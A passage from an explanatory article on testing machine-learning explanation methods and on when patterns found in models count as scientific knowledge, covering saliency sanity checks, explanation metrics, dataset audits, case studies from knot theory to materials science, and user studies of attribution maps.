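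Steging and colleagues then checked whether SHAP and LIME would have revealed the problem. SHAP did for networks trained on only 2,400 cases: it ranked distance about as low as the irrelevant features, and gender and patient type didn't make the top 20. For the networks trained on 50,000 cases, SHAP gave high importance to both distance and patient type, although the networks still got more than a third of the special distance cases wrong. The LIME explanations the researchers examined agreed with SHAP.

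These networks relied on the right features but combined them incorrectly. An attribution doesn't show the rule that connects the features, so the same problem could arise with newer and larger networks. However, people rarely know the complete rule outside invented laws.

Sometimes it's enough to change how the inputs look while keeping the rule the same. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained networks to tell whether a triangle pointed upwards, then tested them on pentagons made by cutting a vertical strip from the middle of each triangle. They used this test because they considered many explanation methods a poor guide to what networks had learned. Networks trained on 100 labelled triangles averaged 67.3% on the pentagons over 30 runs, compared with 85.5% for networks also trained on information about which part of each image mattered. A low score is harder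 to interpret here than in the legal study, because a network might classify triangles correctly but fail on an unfamiliar outline.

### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

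Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test. Guided Backpropagation, which resembles the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like an edge detector's output and hardly changed even when all the weights were random. A method like this can't show what a particular network has learned.

Integrated gradients depends on the model's weights, but someone looking at an ordinary map might not notice. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they kept positive and negative values separate, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

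SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), clearly passes a test that compares its explanations for a trained network with those for a fully randomised one. Across 100 photographs, the regions it selected for the two networks had an average overlap of 0.042, where 1 means identical regions.

Passing the check is still weak evidence that an explanation method is correct. Reversing a perfect method's ranking of the pixels would make it wrong, but its output would still change with the model's weights, so it would pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call such checks necessary but not sufficient.

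Even a failed weight-randomisation test can depend on the task. In photographs with one main object, the maps for trained and random networks may look alike because both outline that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, marking the object that mattered to each trained network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only as a complementary check because of its known shortcomings.

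### Scoring an explanation

Several metrics are meant to score explanations directly. Ground-truth metrics compare an explanation with a correct one, for instance by counting how many of the most important features they share, but for most real models nobody knows the correct explanation. Sensitivity metrics alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. They don't require a known correct explanation, but they run the model on artificial inputs, as LIME and SHAP do, so they can produce the same errors.

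AXE, which Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, designed for tables of data, avoids both requirements. For each case, it works as follows:

1. Take the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the *k* cases in the real data that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the original case from its outputs for those *k* cases.

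The score is the share of cases where this prediction matches the model's actual output.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME or SHAP. The models used sex or race to make decisions about real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs these methods generate, so the explanations identified a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the false one in all ten comparisons. Two sensitivity metrics failed to do so in three and seven of the comparisons, respectively.

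But AXE measures how well features predict a model's output, not whether the model relies on them. For the marker-only model at the first hospital, an explanation that named only the shadow would score 86%, the share of patients for whom the two cues agree. If the cues always agreed, it would score 100%. AXE can also undervalue a feature that a model uses. In the earlier suppressor example, the model relied on *X*₂ to remove noise, but its output was independent of *X*₂. An explanation that ranked *X*₂ first would score about 50%, no better than guessing.

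Biecek and colleagues note that different measures of explanation quality often contradict each other. A high score on one measure is therefore a reason to test an explanation further, but it isn't enough to accept it.

### Repeating the test

Some explanation methods are partly random, so researchers should run them with several seeds and ignore features whose importance changes substantially between runs. Agreement between different methods does not by itself confirm a result, because the methods can share a weakness. For example, all five methods in the watermark study highlighted the watermark even in models trained on data without watermarks.

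Repeating the test on newly trained models shows whether one model's reliance on a feature is an accident of training or shared by all accurate models, which is a separate question from whether that one model relies on it. Fisher's range of a feature's importance over the Rashomon set, the set of models with near-best accuracy, can also show whether the reliance is shared.

Suppose a model at the first hospital follows the marker in a fraction *p* of the cases where the marker and the shadow disagree, and the shadow in the rest. Its accuracy is 0.90 + 0.05*p*. Shuffling the markers among patients makes its accuracy 0.90 − 0.40*p*. The marker's permutation importance is the difference, 0.45*p*.

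The best possible accuracy is 95%. A model within one percentage point of that must have *p* of at least 0.8, so every such model relies heavily on the marker, whose importance is between 36 and 45 percentage points. If we accept models within five percentage points of the best, the shadow-only model also qualifies, and the range of importance extends down to zero.

A lower limit well above zero therefore means that high accuracy on these data requires the feature. If the range includes zero, only a direct test of the particular model can show whether it relies on the feature. A range estimated from a sample of neural networks can also be too narrow, because networks from one training procedure may all rely on the feature to a similar degree, while other accurate models rely on it more or less.

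### Searching the data before training

Hypotheses about what a model relies on can also come from auditing the dataset. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, developed G-AUDIT to look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains the main model. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, it measures the two properties a useful shortcut needs: utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the input.

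They applied it to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with labels for malignant and benign. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height may indicate which camera or clinic a photograph came from. The original height was still easy to detect after the researchers resized all the photographs to the same dimensions. They estimated that a model that fully exploited a shortcut this strong could lose about 0.2 in AUROC if the association between height and the label disappeared. Skin colour was moderately detectable but almost useless for predicting the label in this data set.

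One data set tested the recognition of stigmatising language in passages from health records. Clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of the three versions, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the attribute with the strongest association.

G-AUDIT can check only attributes that someone has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the examples of rulers, which are common in photographs from cancer clinics, and skin markings drawn by clinicians. Neither was recorded for the skin-lesion photographs, so the audit could not have flagged either directly.

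Ravuru and Srivastava's system partly avoids this limit. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns as short pieces of code, which the system tests for association with the labels on two separate parts of the data. In a collection of online comments, the patterns it found covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had labelled. However, the system can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as simple rules, such as writing style.

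Like Jablonka's proxy models, these audits show what a model could exploit, not what it actually exploits. Their predictions can still be good. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of G-AUDIT, compared its results with hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified artefacts almost invisible to people.

### Strength and cost

The table orders the tests roughly from strongest to weakest as evidence that a particular model relies on a particular feature.

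| Test | What a clear result can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the feature, with control edits | This model relies on it for these inputs | Low if the feature is easy to edit |
| Test set built from a known rule | This model gets a particular part of the rule wrong | Little computation, but requires knowing the rule |
| Data from another group, period or site | This model does worse when conditions change | High if someone has to collect new data |
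| Range over the Rashomon set | High accuracy requires the feature | Often dozens of training runs or more |
| Retraining without the feature | The feature adds information to the others | At least one training run |
| Data-set audit | A model could use the feature as a shortcut | Low if the feature is on record |
| AXE | The highlighted features predict the model's output | Low |
| Randomising the weights | The explanation depends on the model's weights | Low |

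For a visible mark such as a tag or a square, altering the feature is the best test to start with because it is the strongest and one of the easiest. Someone could paste the mark onto a few dozen images and erase it from a few dozen others in an afternoon. Blur and detector noise are harder to change without affecting the rest of the image, so it may be worth paying for data from another site to test for them. Retraining makes more sense after a direct test has confirmed the shortcut, because it can then produce a replacement model that never had access to that shortcut.

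## When does a pattern found in a model count as knowledge about the world?

A scientist who confirms that a model relies on a feature has learned something about the model, but usually wants to learn about what it predicts. For example, if a network predicts a material's composition from two streaks in an image, the scientist may want to know whether the streaks also depend on composition in images from other laboratories. Philosophers and statisticians have different views on when a model can help answer such questions, and several published discoveries can be used to test those views.

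### Auditing a model or learning from it

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor checks the model against something people already know or require, such as the laws of physics or a rule against discrimination, and should be sceptical of the model. A scientist who hopes to learn something new from the model has to trust it to some extent, but should do so only after several rounds of auditing and improvement. The study of the two titanium-alloy networks was an audit, because researchers already knew that the diffraction rings were the right evidence.

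It's fairly easy to learn from a traditional scientific model because each part of it stands for something. Freiesleben's team illustrates this with grades from Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. A fictional researcher called Laura fits a straight line that predicts a student's maths grade from their Portuguese grade *x*:

10.46 + 0.77(*x* − 12.55).

The model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in maths, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. If the linear model's assumptions hold, Laura can read this relationship directly off the model as a finding about students.

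Laura then trains a neural network on all the available information, including the students' ages and their parents' education. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from four points to three. The network uses more features than the line and a more flexible formula, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But no single number in the network represents anything about students. A large weight may raise or lower the predicted grade, depending on all the other weights. Some researchers hope to find individual neurons that represent concepts, but Freiesleben and colleagues point to one in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

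They suggest treating the whole network as an estimate of some property of the data. The loss that training minimises determines which property. If the loss is mean squared error, the ideal model, meaning the one with the lowest possible loss, outputs the average value of the target for each input, written E[*Y* | *X*]. If the loss is the share of wrong labels, the ideal model outputs only the most likely label. If the loss penalises inaccurate probabilities, it outputs the true probability of each label. A real model can help with a scientific question only if someone could calculate the answer from the ideal model's output and knowledge of how the features vary.

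Laura's question is what maths grade to expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade. The ideal network *m* uses every feature, but she can average its predictions over the students who have that Portuguese grade:

E[*Y* | *X*ₚ = *x*] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ = *x*].

To get the answer for a grade of 12, for example, she runs the network on the students who got 12 in Portuguese and averages the outputs. Some grades are rare, so she adds copies of the data with each Portuguese grade shifted up or down by up to three points. She justifies this by saying that grades are noisy anyway. The resulting curve is a conditional partial dependence plot.

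Conditional versions of permutation importance and Shapley values also estimate properties of the data. The usual versions are less suitable for this because they can run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. The earlier advice, for finding out what a model relies on, was the opposite. Conditional filling wrongly credited the lung shadow in the marker-only model, but the shadow does indicate disease, so the same credit would be reasonable in a study of the disease.

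### How far off can the answer be?

Laura's curve has two sources of error, because her network isn't the ideal one and she has a limited number of students to average over. Freiesleben and colleagues estimate both errors by repeating the analysis on different samples of the data and measuring how much the curve varies. For Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, the confidence interval is narrow. Outside that range, the true average could be far from the curve because few students have such grades. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network.

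The interval that covers both errors requires the untestable assumption that networks trained on different samples are right on average. If every network misses the same pattern, the curves will agree and the interval will be narrow but wrong.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model is close enough to the ideal one. Suppose a researcher at the first hospital in the earlier example wants to know how likely disease is in a patient with a shadow. The right answer is 90%. The marker-only model gives a probability of 95% with a marker and 5% without, and 86% of patients with a shadow also have a marker, so its average for patients with a shadow is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.05 = 82%. The ideal model uses both cues, giving 99% to a patient with both and 32% to one with only a shadow, which averages to the correct 90%. Both models have an accuracy of 95% because they assign the same label to every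 patient, but their scores would differ on a metric that evaluates the probabilities.

Laura may not need a network for this question, since she could average the actual maths grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben's team recommends a model mainly when the features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure or becomes known only later. The model can then fill in the missing target values. They advise against using a model when scientists can calculate the property more reliably another way.

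### Association and cause

Even a perfect version of Laura's curve would describe only an association. She might also want to know whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's maths, but she can't learn that directly from the data because nobody intervened to change the grades.

In an invented example, half of the students get help with schoolwork at home, and this help is the only thing Laura has measured that affects maths grades.

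| | Share with a high Portuguese grade | Average maths grade |
|---|---|---|
| Help at home | 80% | 14 |
| No help | 20% | 10 |

Students with a high Portuguese grade have an average maths grade of 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2, while the others average 10.8. The difference of 2.4 points is real, and a network could use it to make good predictions in any school with the same pattern, but tutoring in Portuguese would not raise maths grades.

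If the network's inputs also include whether a student gets help at home, its ideal output is 14 with help and 10 without, whatever the Portuguese grade. Laura can then set everyone's Portuguese grade to high, average the predictions over all students, and do the same with everyone's grade set to low. She gets 12 both times, which correctly shows that Portuguese has no effect. This procedure produces an ordinary partial dependence plot. The conditional version still gives 13.2 and 10.8, because it estimates the association.

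An ordinary partial dependence plot can reveal a causal effect, but only if the features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, they must account for whatever affects both grades and must not include anything that the Portuguese grade affects. For instance, if better Portuguese helps students understand written maths problems, the plot will miss part of the effect when the network also receives a score for understanding them. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that learning about causes requires data from interventions, strong assumptions that the data can't test, or both. A study that tutored a randomly chosen half of the students would measure the effect of tutoring without assuming that Laura had thought of every common cause.

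### Evidence that links a model to its subject

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon even when the model's workings are opaque. On this view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

One of her examples is a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent people of two races. Any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind moves to the nearest free square, and this continues until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin would stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind.

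Anyone can understand how this model works, but at first it showed only that mild preferences could segregate a city. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people have such preferences and move because of them, which came many years later and was limited. They didn't need to know whether a version of the model ran on a computer or a checkerboard. So understanding a model completely isn't enough to understand the world, and some details of the model don't matter for this purpose.

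However, scientists need to know something about the inside of a neural network before they can collect the right evidence. A century of research on X-ray diffraction supports the titanium-alloy network that used the rings, but not the one that used background noise. Someone who didn't know which network was which couldn't use that research to support either. In later work, Sullivan says that the features a model relies on at a high level matter more than the details of its calculations. Explanation methods could help identify those features, as long as researchers then check that the model really relies on them.

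Whether this counts as understanding depends on how demanding a definition we use. Knowing that composition depends on the rings is a modest kind of understanding. Explaining how one determines the other requires a law or mechanism, which a network may not contain in any recognisable form. The network that predicted planetary orbits without Newton's law is an example.

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares scientific machine-learning models to highly idealised toy models like Schelling's. Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) instead treats these machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities, such as Kepler's ellipses, without deriving them from an underlying mechanism. Jensen's comparison seems better for most networks, because the engineers who train them start with data and often have no mechanism to build on, whereas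 Schelling started with a mechanism and lacked data.

### Is success on new data a successful prediction?

Philosophers often give a theory more credit for predicting a fact than for accommodating it (being built to fit it). Einstein didn't adjust general relativity to match the bending of starlight by the Sun, so the theory earned more credit when astronomers observed the bending. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) ask in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* whether a network's correct answers on new data deserve similar credit.

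Pizzochero and Ratti borrow the idea of a real pattern from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. An image of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits to list, but if the dots form five evenly spaced bars, describing the bars is enough. They argue that training selects a model for the patterns in its data rather than for individual examples. A held-out image from the same source contains the same patterns, so a correct answer on it is an accommodation even though the model has never seen the image.

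A real pattern in this sense may still be a shortcut. The way one hospital stains its tissue samples makes its images easier to compress, just as the signs of cancer do. Pizzochero and Ratti therefore look for patterns that also hold in data from another source. They trained a network to detect breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, using ten slides from one Dutch hospital, with two held out for testing. The network's AUROC was 0.98 on the held-out slides and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. They conclude that the network had learned something the hospitals share, which they take to be signs of cancer.

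The test rules out complete dependence on the first hospital's staining, but not a shortcut that works in both hospitals. Training also varied the brightness and colour of the images at random, which may have made the network less likely to rely on the stain.

Pizzochero and Ratti also argue that even the answers at the second hospital are mostly accommodations. Their prediction score measures how far an image is from its nearest training images, using the activations in one of the network's last layers. A score of 0 means that the image has the same activations as a training image, and 1 is the largest possible distance. With ten neighbours, the median was 0.11 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong, so the correctly classified images tended to be closer to the training images.

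They also found low scores for ESM-2, a much larger model with 650 million adjustable numbers that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. They tested it on 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended. Its 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17.

But the score measures the distance between images as the network represents them. A network that had learned to ignore staining would place a tumour from the second hospital close to similar tumours from the first, so the score would be low because the network was robust. Held-out images from the first hospital scored almost the same as images from the second, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Pizzochero and Ratti's. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the score. They say that confidence in a model should rise when it succeeds after a change in the data, especially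 a change that removes patterns scientists don't care about.

### Using a model as a guide

How a model arrived at its output may not matter much if the output only suggests an idea. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that the ideas are right. A chemist's theory is no less sound if the idea for it came from a dream. Similarly, scientists can use an opaque network to decide what to investigate, as long as they justify the result by other means. Opacity is a problem when the output is itself the finding, for example when a doctor bases a diagnosis on it.

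One of Duede's cases is a 2018 study of where aftershocks happen. The best available theory predicted their locations with an AUROC of only 0.583, and a neural network reached 0.85. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. One was the maximum change in shear stress, a force that makes rock slide sideways. None of the three was an input to the network. Duede argues that geophysicists could then justify a better theory in the usual way, from physical principles and the theory's own success at prediction.

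The argument is sound but limited, because a quantity that explains a network's predictions doesn't necessarily explain earthquakes. Someone still has to test the quantity directly on aftershocks. The network's advantage over the old theory is also less informative than it looks, because the old theory's score of 0.583 is barely better than chance. A formula much simpler than the network might have beaten it too.

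### A theorem about knots

The other case is one of the clearest discoveries to come from an explanation. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) studied mathematical knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. The team suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

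Researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never off by more than 2. To find out which invariants mattered, the researchers averaged the size of the loss's gradient with respect to each one over the whole data set. Three stood out, and a new network given only those three was about as accurate as the first, so they contained nearly all the relevant information.

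From the three numbers the mathematicians constructed a new quantity, the natural slope. It is the real part of λ/μ, where λ and μ are complex numbers that describe the geometry close to the knot. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%. This suggested that twice the signature, 2σ, is never very far from the slope, and they conjectured that for some constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ every knot *K* of the type they studied satisfies

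|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ vol(*K*) + *c*₂,

where vol is the volume of the surrounding space.

Several large data sets supported this conjecture, including one with about 1.7 million knots, but it was false. The team found counterexamples by constructing knots from braids of a special form. They then looked again at the explanation and brought in another invariant with a high score, the injectivity radius (inj), which is small if the space contains a very short loop. This time they could prove the result. There is a constant *c* such that

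|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³.

The explanation identified the three invariants used in the formula. The proof covers infinitely many knots and would still be valid if the network had been wrong about all of them. Duede points out that researchers could have found the invariants without gradients, by trying different combinations of inputs. So the explanation saved work but did not help justify the theorem.

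The first conjecture held for ordinary knots but failed for unusual ones that the mathematicians built on purpose. In the earlier terminology, the pattern was informative and the network relied on it, but it wasn't valid outside the data. This is a useful warning for sciences that don't have proofs, because a chemist or biologist usually can't construct the exceptions so easily.

Davies and colleagues also used the method on a 40-year-old problem about symmetry, which is whether a certain polynomial can always be calculated from a graph without using the labels on its edges. A network predicted the polynomial fairly well, and gradients showed that edges of one type appeared unusually often in the parts of the graph that mattered most to its predictions. The pattern persisted over ten retrainings. Guided by it, the mathematicians found a way to split the graph into two parts and proved that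 the polynomial can be calculated from them. They also conjectured a more general formula that would solve the original problem. The formula was correct in about three million cases but still unproven when the paper appeared.

### Streaks in electron-diffraction images

Experimental scientists have to check such ideas with more measurements. Harris, Gemperline and colleagues (2025) grew 31 thin films of a crystal containing strontium and titanium for *Deep learning with reflection high-energy electron diffraction images to predict cation ratio*. While a film grows, an electron beam grazing its surface produces a pattern of streaks on a screen. Researchers routinely judge how growth is going from this pattern, but it's hard to get a precise composition from it.

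The team trained a network to predict the strontium fraction from the final image of each film. They took the correct answers from X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, a separate measurement made after growth. The predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in composition across the ten films in the validation set. The average over three splits of the data was 83%.

A version of Grad-CAM highlighted two kinds of streak, called (01) and (02), more strongly than the bright central one. The researchers used this to guide a manual search, in which they fitted curves to the streaks and found that the ratios of their brightness and of their distances from the centre both rose with the strontium fraction. As far as they knew, nobody had reported either correlation before. They suspect that a surplus of one metal distorts the crystal and changes how it scatters electrons.

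The map showed where to look, and the fitted curves showed that the correlations don't depend on the network. But the curves came from the same 31 films, so they can't show whether the correlations hold for other films. The team made the films on one automated machine, alternating between two source materials. Using a single source is more common and might affect the surface and the streaks differently.

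The validation score may also be too high. The researchers used about 16 recipes, made two films of different thickness with nearly every one, and report that each recipe gave a very repeatable composition. They shuffled the films before splitting them into 21 for training and 10 for validation. If a validation film was one of a pair, there was a 70% chance that the other was in the training set, so the network could have done well partly by recognising the recipe. Keeping each pair in the same set would test the network better, and the correlations could be checked on a new batch of films from another machine.

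### Antibiotics and chess

Chemists have introduced only a few new classes of antibiotics in the past 40 years, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* (2024). Wong and colleagues used an explainable network to look for another. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* (2026) reports that they measured the antibiotic activity of 39,312 compounds and their toxicity to human cells. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and used them to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds.

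Wong and colleagues' explanations identified the substructure, or part of a molecule, responsible for a high score. If many promising compounds share a substructure, chemists can treat them as a class and make new variants. Wong and colleagues used cells and mice to test the resulting hypothesis that compounds with the substructure kill bacteria without harming human cells.

Those experiments could have confirmed the drugs even if the explanation had been wrong, because they only tested whether the compounds stop an infection. To find out whether the substructure is responsible, a chemist has to change it while keeping the rest of the molecule the same and see if the activity disappears. It also helps to compare compounds that have the substructure with compounds that lack it but that the network scored equally highly. If both groups work equally often, the explanation added nothing to the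 predictions.

Predictions alone have been enough to find a new antibiotic. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* (2026) describes how Stokes and colleagues trained a network on the effects of 2,335 compounds on the bacterium *E. coli*. Its predictions led them to halicin, an antibiotic with an unusual structure and a new way of killing bacteria. The 2026 workflow also uses explanations to decide which natural products to test first. This is a sensible use of explanations, because if a suggestion is wrong, the only loss is the experiment that refutes it.

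In chess, the independent check was whether people could learn from the model's patterns. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas in AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from the network's internals, chose positions that illustrated each one, and showed them to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four improved at solving such positions.

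The grandmasters' improvement is good evidence that the concepts are not just noise, since top players are unlikely to learn from meaningless examples. Grandmasters have also studied the game so thoroughly that an idea they don't already use may well be new. But four people is a small sample, and practice alone can improve puzzle results. If the right answers were AlphaZero's own moves, the players may also have learned to imitate the program without knowing why a move is good. A stronger test would be whether they win more games in positions where a concept applies.

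### When accurate models disagree about chemistry

Few papers report an explanation that would have misled scientists, but *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (Esders, Schnake and colleagues, 2024) comes close. The team studied networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Chemists use such networks to simulate how molecules move, because exact quantum calculations take too long. The team built on an existing version of LRP, which assigns relevance to chains of atoms instead of single atoms, to measure how strongly each pair of atoms interacts according to the network.

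Two types of network, SchNet and PaiNN, had learned three of the four principles of chemistry they were compared with, such as that the interaction between two atoms depends on what other atoms are nearby. They violated the fourth, that interactions weaken with distance according to a power law.

The two types also gave conflicting results when predicting energy. At bonding distance, SchNet assigned its strongest interactions to pairs of nitrogen atoms, while PaiNN assigned those pairs its weakest. A chemist who had analysed only one type might have published a discovery about nitrogen that the other would contradict. Esders and colleagues can't say which is right, and there may be no right answer. They note that chemistry has no agreed definition of the interaction strength between two atoms in a molecule. Many ways of dividing a molecule's energy among its atoms add up to the same total,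 and the networks were trained only on the total. In the terms used by Freiesleben's team, researchers couldn't answer the question even with the ideal model.

The same study shows why low error isn't enough reason to trust a model as a description of nature. Esders and colleagues trained five versions of PaiNN, each with a different number of layers, on a 42-atom molecule and ran 30 simulations with each version. The table gives the average test errors, in kilocalories per mole for energy and kilocalories per mole per ångström for forces.

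| Layers | Energy error | Force error | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 11 of 30 |

All the energy errors were well below 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. The one-layer version had a lower energy error than the two-layer version and almost the same force error, but most of its simulations became unstable. The test data came from a single long simulation that mostly stayed close to a few stable shapes, so a network could score well without learning much about the shapes in between.

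Esders and colleagues found that the versions that departed furthest from known chemistry were the unstable ones. This audit worked because chemists already knew the principles, and the simulations independently confirmed its result. But there were only five versions, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them unreasonable, so we can't tell how well such an audit would predict failures in general.

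### How many ideas didn't work?

Journals mostly publish discoveries that succeeded, so these cases can't show how often explanations lead scientists to correct findings. The team that studied knots was unusual in reporting its false conjecture. Harris and colleagues report two new correlations but not how many other measurements of the streaks they tried.

The number of attempts matters because some patterns will appear by chance. With 31 films, a measurement unrelated to composition has a 5% chance of showing a correlation of at least 0.36 in either direction. Someone who tries 20 such measurements, all independent of each other, has a 64% chance of finding at least one correlation that strong. The correlations in the electron-diffraction study look much stronger, so chance probably doesn't explain them, but readers need to know the number of attempts to judge a weaker result.

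Confirmation is also less reliable when few of the hypotheses drawn from explanations are true. Suppose explanations yield 100 hypotheses and 10 are true. Experiments that detect 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones would confirm 8 true hypotheses and 4 or 5 false ones, so about a third of the confirmed hypotheses would be wrong. If researchers repeated the experiments on new samples and kept only the hypotheses that passed both times, about 97% of those would be true.

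## What is missing when a decision rests on accuracy and explanations?

Scientists who draw a wrong conclusion from a model can often correct it with the next experiment, but a factory shipping parts or a hospital treating patients has to act on the evidence it already has and may be unable to undo a mistake.

In industries such as nuclear power and railways, engineers organise evidence about a system in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the evidence is a test score and some explanations, the argument usually has steps that neither supports. The assurance gap is the difference between what people need to know about a model to make a decision and what its scores and explanations establish.

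### An assurance case for titanium brackets

Suppose a manufacturer makes aircraft brackets from Ti–6Al–4V by melting metal powder with a laser. The metal cools so quickly that it contains almost no beta phase, so the manufacturer heats the brackets afterwards to produce a mixture of alpha and beta. It releases a batch only if the beta fraction is at least 6%, and it wants a neural network to estimate this fraction from X-ray diffraction images.

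The claim is that every batch the network passes contains at least 6% beta phase. The evidence is a low error on images of past batches and a heatmap that marks the beta rings. To get from this evidence to the claim, the argument needs at least these steps:

| Step in the argument | Test score | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| The network agrees with conventional analysis on past batches | Supports it | No evidence |
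| Conventional analysis measures the beta fraction correctly | No evidence | No evidence |
| The network's estimate depends on the beta rings | No evidence | Suggests it |
| The estimate will also be right for a batch that has gone wrong | No evidence | No evidence |
| If the estimate is wrong, someone will notice | No evidence | Might help |

A good accuracy score and a correct map together would not establish that a network gives the right answers for the right reason. The map would show only that the rings matter, and a network can still combine the right features in the wrong way, as the networks that learned the fictional pension law did.

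In the last step, companies often give heatmaps to an engineer or doctor, hoping that this person will recognise when the model is using the wrong evidence. Researchers have tested whether people do recognise this.

### Do people notice when a model uses the wrong evidence?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a fictional company that sells models for recognising animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, a model's predictions and its attribution maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for three of the models, with three attribution methods (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image):

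| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Most said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended selling it.

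The study concludes that people failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on predictions. This seems slightly too harsh for two of the methods. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people rated the background model two points lower than the normal one, but with integrated gradients they rated the two models the same.

Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may behave differently on tasks where they have no expertise. Most people can tell when a model gets a dog's breed badly wrong, but an engineer can't see from a diffraction image whether the beta fraction is 4% or 9%, and so would have to depend more on the map.

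A larger study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, tested professionals on their own kind of work. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states each assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps of the patients' chest X-rays.

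Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, for instance by making a model predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The heatmap for such a model could highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

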